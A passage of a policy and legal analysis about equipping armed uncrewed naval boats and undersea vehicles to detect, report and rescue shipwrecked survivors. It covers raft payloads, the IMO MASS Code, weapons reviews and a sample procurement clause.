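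This equipment adds little weight. Ning and Vandewalle ran their most demanding detector on a small computer that drew about 15 watts and handled seven images a second. Most of the expense comes from collecting images and testing the software at sea. Cameras give off no signal, but using radar or sending the message does. Staying to watch uses fuel the boat might need to get home.

The most likely failures are a jammed link, a dirty lens and an operator who ignores alarms after too many false ones. Software that works without an operator should therefore send a small picture with each alarm, or store it if the link is down, so that a person can judge it later. With those precautions, any armed boat that survives its attack could report survivors, so there is no good engineering reason to exempt small boats.

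### Releasing rafts and flotation

Survivors may still need help staying afloat after a vessel reports them. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Coito, 2021), a US Coast Guard officer's study of crewless shipping, suggests that a vessel that can't take people aboard could still release a raft and some water, food and medical supplies as a "bridge" until crewed rescuers arrive.

An uncrewed vessel can launch a life raft with ordinary equipment. The packed raft sits in a hard canister on a cradle. On command, a latch opens and the canister rolls into the sea, still tied to the boat by a line. As the boat moves away, the line pulls tight and opens a gas cylinder, which inflates the raft. Small uncrewed boats have done similar work for years. Zhang, Huang and Qian (2026), in *Design and Control of the "QuadBoat"*, list a catamaran called ROAZ that finds people with infrared and colour cameras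 and releases survival capsules, and a remotely controlled lifeguard boat called EMILY that dates from 2010.

The International Life-Saving Appliance Code, which governs merchant ships' safety equipment, is a reasonable guide to the raft's weight. It limits a packed raft, including its container and equipment, to 185 kg if the ship's crew must be able to move it by hand. Fully supplied rafts for 25 people come close to that limit. The supplies include 1.5 litres of water and 10,000 kilojoules of food per person, which weigh about 50 kg in total. Without the food and water, the raft weighs roughly 135 kg and suits a place where rescuers will arrive within a day or so.

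The Corsair can carry a payload of 1,000 pounds (454 kg), according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Corsair Naval Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew After Oman Crash*. The table shows what it could carry in place of sensors or weapons, assuming that a life jacket weighs 1 kg and a survivor in wet clothes weighs 90 kg. It excludes the weight of the cradles and latches.

| Load | Weight | People it helps | Payload left |
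|---|---|---|---|
| Two 25-person rafts with food and water | 370 kg | 50 | 84 kg |
| Three 25-person rafts without food and water | about 405 kg | 75 | about 49 kg |
| One 25-person raft without food and water, and 70 life jackets | about 205 kg | 25 in the raft, 70 with life jackets | about 249 kg |
| Survivors carried aboard | about 450 kg | 5 | almost nothing |

On paper, a seven-metre boat that could carry five of the corvette's seventy survivors could carry rafts for all of them, because a raft weighs five to eight kilograms for each person it holds and a person weighs more than ten times as much. But the three raft canisters would use most of the payload and leave no room for a weapon, so the boat would serve as a rescue boat travelling with armed ones. An armed boat could more plausibly carry one raft, which would take 30 to 40 per cent of its payload.

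Space may be a tighter limit than weight. A canister for 25 people is typically about a metre and a half long and two-thirds of a metre across, which takes up a lot of deck on a boat that size. Canisters carried high make the boat roll more and make it easier to spot on radar. They also reduce its speed or range. A commercial 25-person raft usually costs several thousand dollars, well under one per cent of the estimated $1.2 million for a Corsair. But someone has to service the raft regularly, and one that has spent months in salt spray may not inflate.

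Wind is a common reason that rafts fail to help survivors. An empty raft can drift faster than a swimmer. If the difference is half a knot, the gap grows by about 15 metres a minute, and an exhausted person in heavy clothes will not catch up. The operator should release the raft upwind of survivors so that it drifts towards them, with a long floating line for them to grab. The boat must also keep its propellers away from them. People who are badly hurt or very cold may reach the raft but be unable to climb in unless someone already inside can pull them.

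Ponzini and colleagues point out that a boat can also tow a raft. Towing can move people away from burning oil or bring two rafts together, but it is too slow for a long journey. The merchant-ship code requires a full raft to withstand towing at only three knots in calm water, and at that speed sixty miles would take twenty hours.

### Taking people aboard

Without any change to its design, an armed boat might pick up a few people who can help themselves, as the Corsair did off Oman. Even for them, getting out of the water is the hardest part. A small boat's freeboard, the height of its side above the waterline, may be half a metre or so, which a fit person with something to hold can manage. A larger vessel's deck may be two metres up or more, and nobody can climb a smooth hull. Survivors need a ladder or net that reaches well below the surface, because without a foothold they have to lift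 their whole weight with their arms. A low platform or ramp at the stern is easier to use, but it puts people close to the propellers, which must be stopped or shielded. In waves, the hull also rises and falls and can hit people alongside. A net weighs very little, and the vessel could keep it rolled up behind a latch until an operator releases it.

None of this helps someone with burned hands, a broken arm or severe cold. Coito calls the lack of human rescuers the "most glaring limitation" of crewless ships and thinks lifting immobilised people without a crew may be close to impossible. Experiments so far support this view. Zhang and colleagues built the QuadBoat, a 25 kg robot boat that stands on four floating legs and lifts objects out of the water between them. It retrieved a mannequin in five of ten outdoor trials, taking just over two minutes on average when it succeeded. An operator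 on shore steered it to the mannequin and back, and printed markers helped its camera find the target. It can lift only 20 kg, less than a quarter of an adult's weight.

Larger vessels could carry the crane-mounted nets that offshore rescue ships already use to scoop people out of the water lying flat, which is how rescuers should lift anyone with hypothermia. An operator could work the crane by remote control, but the ship's pitching and the video delay would make this difficult, and a mistake could crush or drown the person in the net. No published trial shows a remote operator doing this at sea with real people. Until one does, other survivors are probably the best help for an injured person, so designers should make it easy for fit people to pull others aboard, with wide ramps, low rails and a sling they can haul on.

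Coito notes that wind and strong currents can push uncrewed vessels off course or stop them from holding position, and that bad weather is often the reason people need rescue. He also expects these vessels to have little capacity for shelter or medical care, especially when many people need help at once.

Halog, writing about merchant ships, is more hopeful about what happens after boarding. Designers could provide an emergency space with food, water and basic medical equipment, and the ship could carry people to shore by itself, although no trained staff could treat them on board. A large enough vessel could carry the corvette's survivors. Seventy people weigh about 6.3 tonnes and need 35 square metres if seated at half a square metre each, or more if some have to lie down. At twelve knots, the sixty miles to land take five hours. A heated, enclosed space with drinking water and blankets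 would keep most of the uninjured alive for that long.

Sparrow and colleagues call caring for the wounded "an almost impossible task" unless the rescued people do it themselves. A warship's own medic may be among the survivors, and a video link to a doctor ashore would help someone with no training to stop bleeding or warm a cold person safely. Space War mentions that uncrewed vehicles have recovered wounded soldiers from the front line in Ukraine. But those soldiers usually have comrades to load them and medics waiting at the other end, and a person with severe burns may not survive five hours with only blankets and advice. A vessel that takes wounded people aboard should therefore head for the nearest crewed ship or helicopter, even if its home port is closer than theirs.

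### Prisoners on an uncrewed vessel

Once people are aboard, the vessel's owner has new duties. Under Article 16 of the Second Geneva Convention, shipwrecked members of enemy forces who fall into a party's hands become prisoners of war. The captor may keep them, or take them to one of its own ports, a neutral port or an enemy port. If it sends them home, they may not serve for the rest of the war.

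The article doesn't specify whether people can fall into the hands of an uncrewed boat. The answer probably depends on who controls where they go. Survivors in a raft dropped by a drone boat are free to paddle away or wait for their own side, so they are not obviously prisoners. Survivors on a vessel that an operator is steering towards the operator's own port have lost that freedom, even with no guard aboard. This gives a navy another reason to prefer rafts, since they let it help the same people while taking on fewer legal duties.

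The Third Geneva Convention, which covers prisoners of war, sets no fixed limit on how long a captor may keep them at sea. But it requires the captor to evacuate them from the combat zone as soon as possible, with enough food, water, clothing and medical attention, and to intern them only on land. A vessel designed to patrol for two months therefore has to break off its patrol and hand over any survivors it takes aboard. The Convention also forbids using prisoners to shield a place from attack, so a vessel with survivors aboard should stay out of the fighting. Neutral civilians are not prisoners of war, and the operator should ask them over an intercom who they are and where they need to go.

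Sparrow and colleagues think that designers must make it impossible for survivors to seize or sabotage the vessel. That is too much to ask of a small open boat, because five people can tear down a mast or smash an antenna with their hands. If they did, the owner would lose a boat it had already risked in battle. Designers should instead limit the harm by leaving out manual controls, locking away the ammunition, and making the codes erase themselves if someone opens the hull. On a larger vessel, a strong door between the emergency space and the machinery would provide much of the protection.

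Two dangers deserve more attention than theft of the vessel. The first is that some uncrewed vessels may carry a charge that destroys them on capture. Such a vessel should never take people aboard unless its operator can first disable the charge with certainty. The second is that an operator may treat all tampering as an attack. The Third Geneva Convention allows only disciplinary punishment for damaging property purely in order to escape, and permits weapons against escaping prisoners only as an extreme measure, after a warning. A survivor who breaks the steering to get home is trying to escape, but one who turns the vessel's gun on a ship is fighting again and can lose protection. A navy could avoid most of these cases by making sure that no weapon on the vessel can fire while survivors are aboard.

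### Undersea vehicles

A submerged vehicle can detect the sound of a ship breaking up, but it has no practical way to detect people floating above it. To find them, it would have to raise a camera mast or surface, and its value depends on staying hidden. A reasonable minimum would be for it to release a small buoy that waits, perhaps an hour, and then transmits the position of the sinking. By then, a vehicle moving at three knots would be three nautical miles away in an unknown direction, leaving a hunter about 28 square nautical miles to search.

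Uncrewed undersea vehicles could feasibly carry life rafts for survivors. Sparrow and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could launch flotation while still submerged, which would make the vehicle harder to locate precisely. Weight is not an obstacle for a vehicle like the Orca, which has a payload of about eight tons. Three fully supplied rafts, enough for 75 people, would use less than a tenth of that.

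Carrying life rafts underwater is harder than their weight suggests. An ordinary raft canister would leak or collapse at depth, so the rafts would need pressure-proof tubes. A dry canister of that size weighs 185 kg but displaces roughly half a tonne of water, so the vehicle has to carry ballast to offset about 300 kg of buoyancy. After releasing the canister, the vehicle is 300 kg too heavy and must pump out water to avoid sinking, which makes noise. The raft also needs to inflate at the surface without a boat to pull its line. It would come up near the wreck, where people are most likely to be, and might strike them.

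The vehicle could release rafts at once and delay only the radio alert, so survivors would get out of the water while it escapes. Enemy ships close enough to see the rafts would learn that a vehicle had been there, but they would already know that something had sunk the ship. The objection that rafts reveal the attacker is stronger when the attack is meant to look like an accident or a mine strike, because a foreign navy's markings on a raft would expose it. Even then, a court shouldn't accept secrecy as a reason for letting people drown. Space in the weapons bay is a better objection, since every tube that holds a raft could have held a torpedo or a mine.

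Sparrow and colleagues raise the possibility that a very large undersea vehicle, one that replaces a medium-sized submarine, could take survivors aboard. The vehicle would need a dry, pressurised compartment with air and heating, and adding one would give up most of what designers save by leaving out the crew. It would be unreasonable to expect this of the vehicles now in service.

### A reasonable minimum for each class

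The table lists proposed minimum capabilities for each class of vessel. The minimums are higher for vessels that survive their own attack, that work far from crewed ships, and that do a job a crewed ship used to do. "Medium" means about the size of Sea Hunter, and "large" means a vessel that replaces a corvette. The proposals apply to vessels that attack ships or aircraft with people aboard, and a navy could meet some of them by sending an unarmed boat with the armed ones. The IMO's draft expectations for crewless merchant ships are stricter in some respects.

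| Vessel class | Reasonable minimum | Reasons | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way boat | Send pictures until impact, so headquarters can report the sinking. No rescue equipment | Nothing remains after the attack, and one raft would take 40 to 60 per cent of a Magura's payload | Humanitarian lawyers, who would want a second boat to stay and watch |
| Small returning boat | Find, track and report people; something to hold and a foothold near the waterline; one raft if it works beyond the reach of crewed ships | It already has a camera and a radio, and a raft place weighs less than a tenth as much as a person | Commanders who need the payload for weapons or fuel |
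| Medium surface vessel | The same, plus four 25-person rafts (about 740 kg), side nets, a ladder and an intercom | The weight is small for its size, and it may be the only vessel for hundreds of miles | Designers who want a clean, low deck that is hard to detect |
| Large surface vessel | The same, plus a way to lift people who can't climb, a heated space with water, a video link to a doctor, and locked controls | The crewed ship it replaces could have taken survivors aboard | Finance ministries that removed the crew to save money, and security staff who fear seizure |
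| Large undersea vehicle | A buoy that sends a delayed alert; rafts where the payload bay allows and trials show that the release works | An alert costs little stealth once the vehicle has left, but searching would expose it | Submarine commanders, who would rather leave no trace |

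## Writing the requirement into rules and purchases

The minimums in that table are proposals that no navy has to meet. Governments could make similar minimums binding in several ways, and some of that work has already begun.

| Route | Who decides | Position in December 2026 | Does it bind navies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety code for crewless merchant ships (the MASS Code) | Member governments of the IMO | Adopted in May 2026 as a voluntary code | No, it excludes warships |
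| Update of the San Remo Manual | Independent experts, who will consult states | Drafting under way, with completion planned for 2027 | No, but navies draw on it for their own manuals |
| Red Cross initiative on the law of war | Governments and the ICRC | Guidance on naval warfare published | No, it creates no new obligations |
| Legal review of new weapons | Each state | Already a duty for states in Additional Protocol I | Yes, but most of the duty to rescue falls outside it |
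| Safety rules for a navy's own craft | Each state | Britain is still working out how to classify its craft | Yes, for that navy |
| Purchase specifications | Each navy | Open to any navy at its next contract | They bind the builder, and the navy can waive them |

### The code for crewless merchant ships

Merchant shipping has made the most progress. In June 2025 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decided that unmanned ships should be able to assist people in distress, according to Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). At its next session, in May 2026, the committee adopted the complete code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which took effect on 1 July. The code covers ships under remote control as well as those that run on their own software.

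Its chapter on search and rescue takes up less than a page of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The goal is that "the duties and tasks regarding search and rescue are fulfilled", and four requirements follow:

- The master should comply with international law on helping people in distress, including the 1974 safety treaty for merchant shipping (SOLAS).
- The ship and its remote control centre should have a plan, specific to that ship, that enables the master to help "when obligated to do so".
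- Any rescue equipment on board should be safe to use with no crew there.
- People whom the ship picks up should have safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety, and a way to communicate with the control centre.

The chapter's requirements are less demanding than the 2025 decision might suggest. They do not specify what equipment a ship must carry, and the last two apply only if the ship has equipment or has already picked someone up. An owner who fitted a net and a ladder and wrote a plan for using them could fairly claim to comply. However, a footnote cites the SOLAS rule on plans for recovering people from the water. SOLAS is mandatory, so the owner of a crewless cargo ship can't easily drop the plan by arguing that the new code is voluntary.

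In 2024 an IMO working group left open whether crewless ships should have to give only limited help. IMRF, the federation of sea-rescue organisations, replied that these ships must be able to recover people and should have the same obligations as crewed ships. It argued that rescue far from land depends on merchant ships, because few rescue vessels or aircraft are available there and coordinators ask the nearest ship to go. The final text keeps the same legal duty for the master, as IMRF wanted, but does not specify any means of lifting an unconscious person out of the sea, which is the hardest part of a rescue without a crew.

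IMRF's argument also matters in war, since civilian ships rescued the crew of the *Magic Seas* and the two Russian airmen. If such ships become uncrewed and can't recover people, those who survive naval attacks will lose some of their most likely rescuers, and attackers will be less able to rely on passing ships to rescue survivors. The chapter could therefore help people whom a drone boat has forced into the water, even though it does not apply to the drone boat itself.

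The code explicitly excludes warships, naval auxiliaries, and other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service. SOLAS also excludes warships (Friedman, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2026). Most armed boats would be too small anyway, because the code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (US Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, and a seven-metre boat is far below the threshold. The committee did invite governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable. This could affect armed boats indirectly, because a company that builds small uncrewed boats for commercial customers may offer the same hull to a navy.

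The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of its voluntary code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Governments will first collect experience with the voluntary code in a trial period, but the working group ran out of time to plan it and left the task to the session in December 2026. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship certification company DNV, says the committee could adopt the mandatory code before the trial period ends. Most of the drone boats now in service will probably have worn out or been sunk by 2032.

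Naval lawyers can still use the code as evidence. Under the code, a human master remains responsible for the ship but need not be aboard. This strengthens the view, reported by Longworth and Dalman, that a commander could serve as master remotely. A government that accepts a remote master for a cargo ship will find it harder to argue that a drone boat cannot have one, and that nobody on its side therefore owes the duty in Article 98.

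The code also counts people in distress among the "third parties" with whom a remote operator should be able to exchange information. A navy's boat would need a loudspeaker and a microphone to do this.

### Expert manuals and government declarations

The San Remo Manual is the most likely place for a statement about uncrewed warships, because navies around the world have based their own manuals on it. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law is hosting the update of the manual, according to its December 2024 statement *Launching the drafting phase of the Project*. The institute's honorary president, Fausto Pocar, chairs the steering committee, and Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, leads the drafting committee. The Norwegian Red Cross helps to raise money. The institute aims to finish during 2027 and plans to consult states both during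 the work and at the end, but the experts can meet only if there is funding.

Progress so far is modest. Experts met in San Remo from 1 to 5 September 2025 and reviewed an initial set of the existing rules, according to the UK government's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026), a report to the UN that draws on a Royal Navy lawyer's participation. The next meeting was due in Singapore later in 2026. IMRF, an observer, lists unmanned systems among the reasons for the update and expected to publish its own wartime guidance for rescue services in 2026. None of these accounts includes draft rules on uncrewed vessels or on rescue.

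The new manual is unlikely to require rafts, because it is meant to restate the law and there is hardly any state practice of fitting armed boats with rescue equipment. Without inventing law, it could reasonably extend paragraph 45, which applies the same rules to surface ships, submarines and aircraft, to uncrewed craft, make clear that a remote commander has to judge what is possible, and list reporting survivors and searching with sensors among the measures that an attacker must consider. The ICRC's 2017 Commentary already supports the last two changes, and the comparison with submarines comes close to supporting the first.

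The consultation gives states a chance to provide the drafters with practice to cite, such as published requirements from several navies that their returning boats carry rescue equipment. If a government says it does this as policy and not because the law requires it, the practice would count for little as evidence of customary law, but the drafters could still mention it in the manual's commentary, where other navies would see it.

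In autumn 2024 the ICRC and a group of states launched an initiative to renew political commitment to the law of war. Egypt, Indonesia and the ICRC led its work on naval warfare. Zeith wrote that search and rescue by warring parties and neutral states would be on the agenda of the group's third consultation in February 2026.

The resulting guidance, Global IHL Initiative's *Naval warfare*, says that it creates no new obligations. It asks governments to put practical measures into military doctrine, training, planning and orders. One measure is to identify "all reasonably foreseeable effects" of an attack at sea on civilians and "other protected persons". This plainly includes a tanker's crew members who end up in the water, but it is less clear whether it includes a frigate's sailors, who gain protection only once they are shipwrecked. The guidance describes the measures as a mixture of existing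 law and good practice. A navy's lawyers will have to work out which is which, and a government that wants to avoid a measure can call it good practice.

Discussions among naval officers are useful for training. In November 2026 the ICRC and the Australian Defence Force brought together 40 navy and coastguard participants from 20 countries in Sydney to discuss subjects including search and rescue in wartime, according to ICRC's *Naval officers from across Indo-Pacific region meet on laws of war* (2026). Revising national manuals may have a more direct effect. The UK government reports that its Ministry of Defence is rewriting the British manual on the law of armed conflict. Barker quoted the current edition as limiting rescuers' duty to what is "consistent with their own security". The new edition could state that the loss of an uncrewed boat does not, by itself, threaten that security.

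### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This review is a good time to consider rescue, because lawyers examine the vessel while its designers can still move a mast or add a ladder.

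Article 36 reviews cover armed boats. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones, treats whether a drone is a "warship" or a "means of warfare" as the most basic legal question. Longworth and Dalman answer that an armed USV is a means of warfare, whatever else it may be. A navy that calls its boat a weapon to avoid a ship's duties therefore places it under Article 36. Fitting missiles to an existing boat should also lead to a review, because the combination is new.

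It is harder to say whether a review covers rescue. Article 36 covers any rule of international law that binds the state, including the Second Geneva Convention. But the reviewer must decide whether the law would prohibit using the boat, and Article 18 of the Convention does not prohibit any weapon, though it requires parties to take all possible measures to rescue survivors after an engagement. A drone boat with no life raft should therefore pass, as a torpedo does.

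The better view is that a reviewer can't reject a boat for lack of rescue equipment but can approve it on conditions. Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, so a reviewer could reasonably find a navy's plan for using the boats unlawful. A navy might, for example, plan to send boats several hundred kilometres out with no camera left after an attack, no ship nearby and nobody assigned to raise the alarm. That plan would lead to a failure to search almost every time. The finding would apply to the plan rather than the boat, however, since a single telephone call to raise the alarm might fix the problem.

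Other rules bear more directly on the boat's use, including the 1936 London Protocol's limits on sinking merchant ships and the ban on attacking people in rafts. A competent review of a returning armed boat could therefore end with conditions like these:

- Operators may use the boat against warships.
- They may use it to sink a merchant ship only if another vessel can take the crew, or if one of the recognised exceptions applies.
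- If the boat selects its own targets, the navy must first test whether its software can tell a raft from a target.
- Each mission order must name the person who will report survivors.

Reviews can do only so much to change navies' behaviour. The duty to review weapons binds only states that have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. States seldom publish the results, so outsiders usually can't check whether reviewers asked about survivors. Britain did publish its procedure in 2016, and in 2024 it announced that it would adapt its reviews to weapons that use artificial intelligence, for which the test on rafts matters most.

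### Regulators and buyers

Navies also have safety rules for their own craft. In Britain, the Defence Maritime Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, oversees them. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports the defence minister Luke Pollard's answer to a member of parliament's question about the rules for uncrewed surface vessels. Pollard said that work with the regulator was continuing and that the Royal Navy already operates its autonomous craft under the ministry's health, safety and environmental framework. The ministry is also working with other departments to keep military rules from diverging from civilian ones, but Pollard's answer did not address survivors.

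An uncrewed naval boat will spend years on patrol in peacetime, when it may come across a capsized yacht or a ditched helicopter from its own navy. A health and safety regulator could require a foothold, a camera check and a reporting procedure for those cases, modelled on the MASS Code's chapter, even if it thinks enemy sailors are outside its job. The equipment would still be on the boat in wartime. Since the ministry wants its rules to stay close to civilian ones, the peacetime argument is probably the easiest to win in Britain.

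Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) at the US Naval Postgraduate School find in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* that the Pentagon and the Navy also have pressing legal and policy questions to answer about how to design and use these craft.

A navy can require rescue equipment on the boats it buys without waiting for new rules. The builder has to meet the navy's specification to be paid, and the specification can include a ladder as easily as a range or a top speed. The navy needs no other state's agreement, and the requirement takes effect with the next delivery. A large buyer can also change what smaller navies receive, because builders prefer to make one version of a hull.

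A rescue requirement in a purchase contract is weak because the navy that sets it can also drop it when money is short, and no survivor can sue over a contract between a ministry and a shipyard. The specification can make the builder provide a raft, but the navy has to use its standing orders to require someone to launch it. A parliament that wants the requirement to last can make it a condition of funding.

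None of these national measures applies to an armed group that builds explosive boats in a workshop. The existing rescue rules for such a group are common Article 3, customary law and Additional Protocol II, in the civil wars that the protocol covers. A government that supplies the group could send only boats that have cameras for reporting survivors.

### A sample clause

A navy buying boats of about the Corsair's size could put the following into its contract and its standing orders:

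1. This clause applies to armed uncrewed surface vessels that can survive their own attack.
2. By day and by night, in waves of up to one metre, the vessel shall detect a floating adult-sized dummy 90 metres away in at least 18 of 20 trial passes. It shall send a picture and a position to the control station, or store them until the link works.
3. The vessel shall have handholds, and a foothold below the waterline, that let a fit adult climb aboard without help.
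4. The vessel shall have a mount from which its operator can release a 25-person life raft. The navy shall fit a raft, or send rafts on another vessel in the group, whenever the nearest crewed ship or aircraft able to collect survivors is more than two hours away.
5. The operator shall be able to make every weapon and explosive charge aboard safe before anyone climbs on.
6. The builder shall repeat the trial in paragraph 2 after any software change that affects detection.
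7. Only the head of the navy may waive a requirement, in writing and with reasons. The navy shall report the number of waivers to parliament each year.

The clause uses "shall" where the MASS Code uses "should", and it leaves out the code's requirement for accommodation, which a seven-metre open boat can't meet. The 90-metre distance comes from Navtech Radar's trial on the Thames. Nobody has shown that a small boat can detect a dummy reliably at that distance in open water, so a navy might have to start with a shorter distance and increase it after trials. Two hours suits water at about 10°C, and a navy that operates in the Arctic should choose a shorter time.

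**Cost.** Suppose a navy buys 100 boats for $120 million, using the estimated Corsair price of $1.2 million each. Keeping 30 rafts for distant missions, at $6,000 each, would add $180,000, or 0.15 per cent. Detecting survivors would cost more. A plausible guess is that collecting images, training the software and running trials would cost $5 million. That is about 4 per cent of the price of 100 boats and 0.4 per cent of the price of 1,000, so small navies would pay the most per boat. They could save a good deal by sharing images and test results.

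The lost payload is a more serious problem than the expense. A fully supplied raft takes about 40 per cent of what a Corsair can carry. A commander who needs ten boats with a full load of weapons will not accept that, so paragraph 4 allows the rafts to travel on another boat. An eleventh boat with two of these rafts would help about 50 people and add 10 per cent to the number of boats. Commanders will sometimes have no eleventh boat and will need the waiver. Counting the waivers would show whether they are exceptions. If a navy waives paragraph 4 on most of its distant missions, the clause has failed, and parliament should ask whether the requirement is wrong or the navy is ignoring it.

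**Reciprocity.** The duty to rescue survivors under Article 18 of the Second Convention does not depend on the enemy's conduct, and the Convention forbids reprisals against the shipwrecked. But the law does not require boats to have a raft or a foothold, so a state could lawfully make those depend on what its enemy does.

A navy would be unwise to forgo rescue equipment, mainly because its own people may need it, as the rescue off Oman showed. If it flies helicopters over the sea, footholds on its uncrewed boats could help save its aircrew. Neutral merchant crews benefit too, and they come from countries whose goodwill both sides usually want. The objection to buying the equipment is much stronger for a state with few sailors or aircrew to lose, because it would be paying almost entirely for other people's benefit. For such a state, the case rests on the moral argument that Sparrow and colleagues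 make.

Publishing the clause could also encourage an enemy navy to reciprocate. If both sides know that a particular light or recorded message means "safe to board", an enemy sailor in a raft has some reason to trust the boat, and the other navy has an incentive to adopt the same signal on its own boats. If either side used the signal to lure people within range, the arrangement would end for both.

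The navy can check fairly easily whether a builder has met the detection requirement, but the reliability of the check depends on the number of trial runs. If a boat detects the dummy only 70 per cent of the time, it has about a 4 per cent chance of passing a test that requires 18 successes in 20 runs. It would have about a 15 per cent chance if the test required 9 in 10, even though the required success rate is the same. The longer test is also harder on a boat that detects the dummy exactly 90 per cent of the time, which would fail it about a third of the time. A sensible builder would therefore aim for 95 per cent, which would pass about nine times in ten. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they would not be if all twenty took place on one calm evening, so the navy should spread them over several days and nights in different seas.

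Paragraph 6 is there because software can change after delivery without anyone noticing. An update that improves the recognition of warships could make the boat worse at recognising swimmers. The MASS Code offers a model for regular checks. It provides for surveys before a ship gets its first certificate, every year after that, and at renewal. A navy could ask its own regulator or a company like DNV to carry out similar surveys. The regulator would be cheaper but works for the same ministry as the people who want the boats in service.

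Other states could check very little. Photographs would show a raft canister or a ladder, but not whether the detection software works or whether an operator ever looks at its alarms. No navy is likely to let an adversary inspect its drone boats. The clause is therefore better suited to national rules that each government enforces on itself than to a treaty that depends on inspection. Outsiders would have to judge compliance after a sinking by whether and when a position report reached the rescue centre, and whether the boat stayed.
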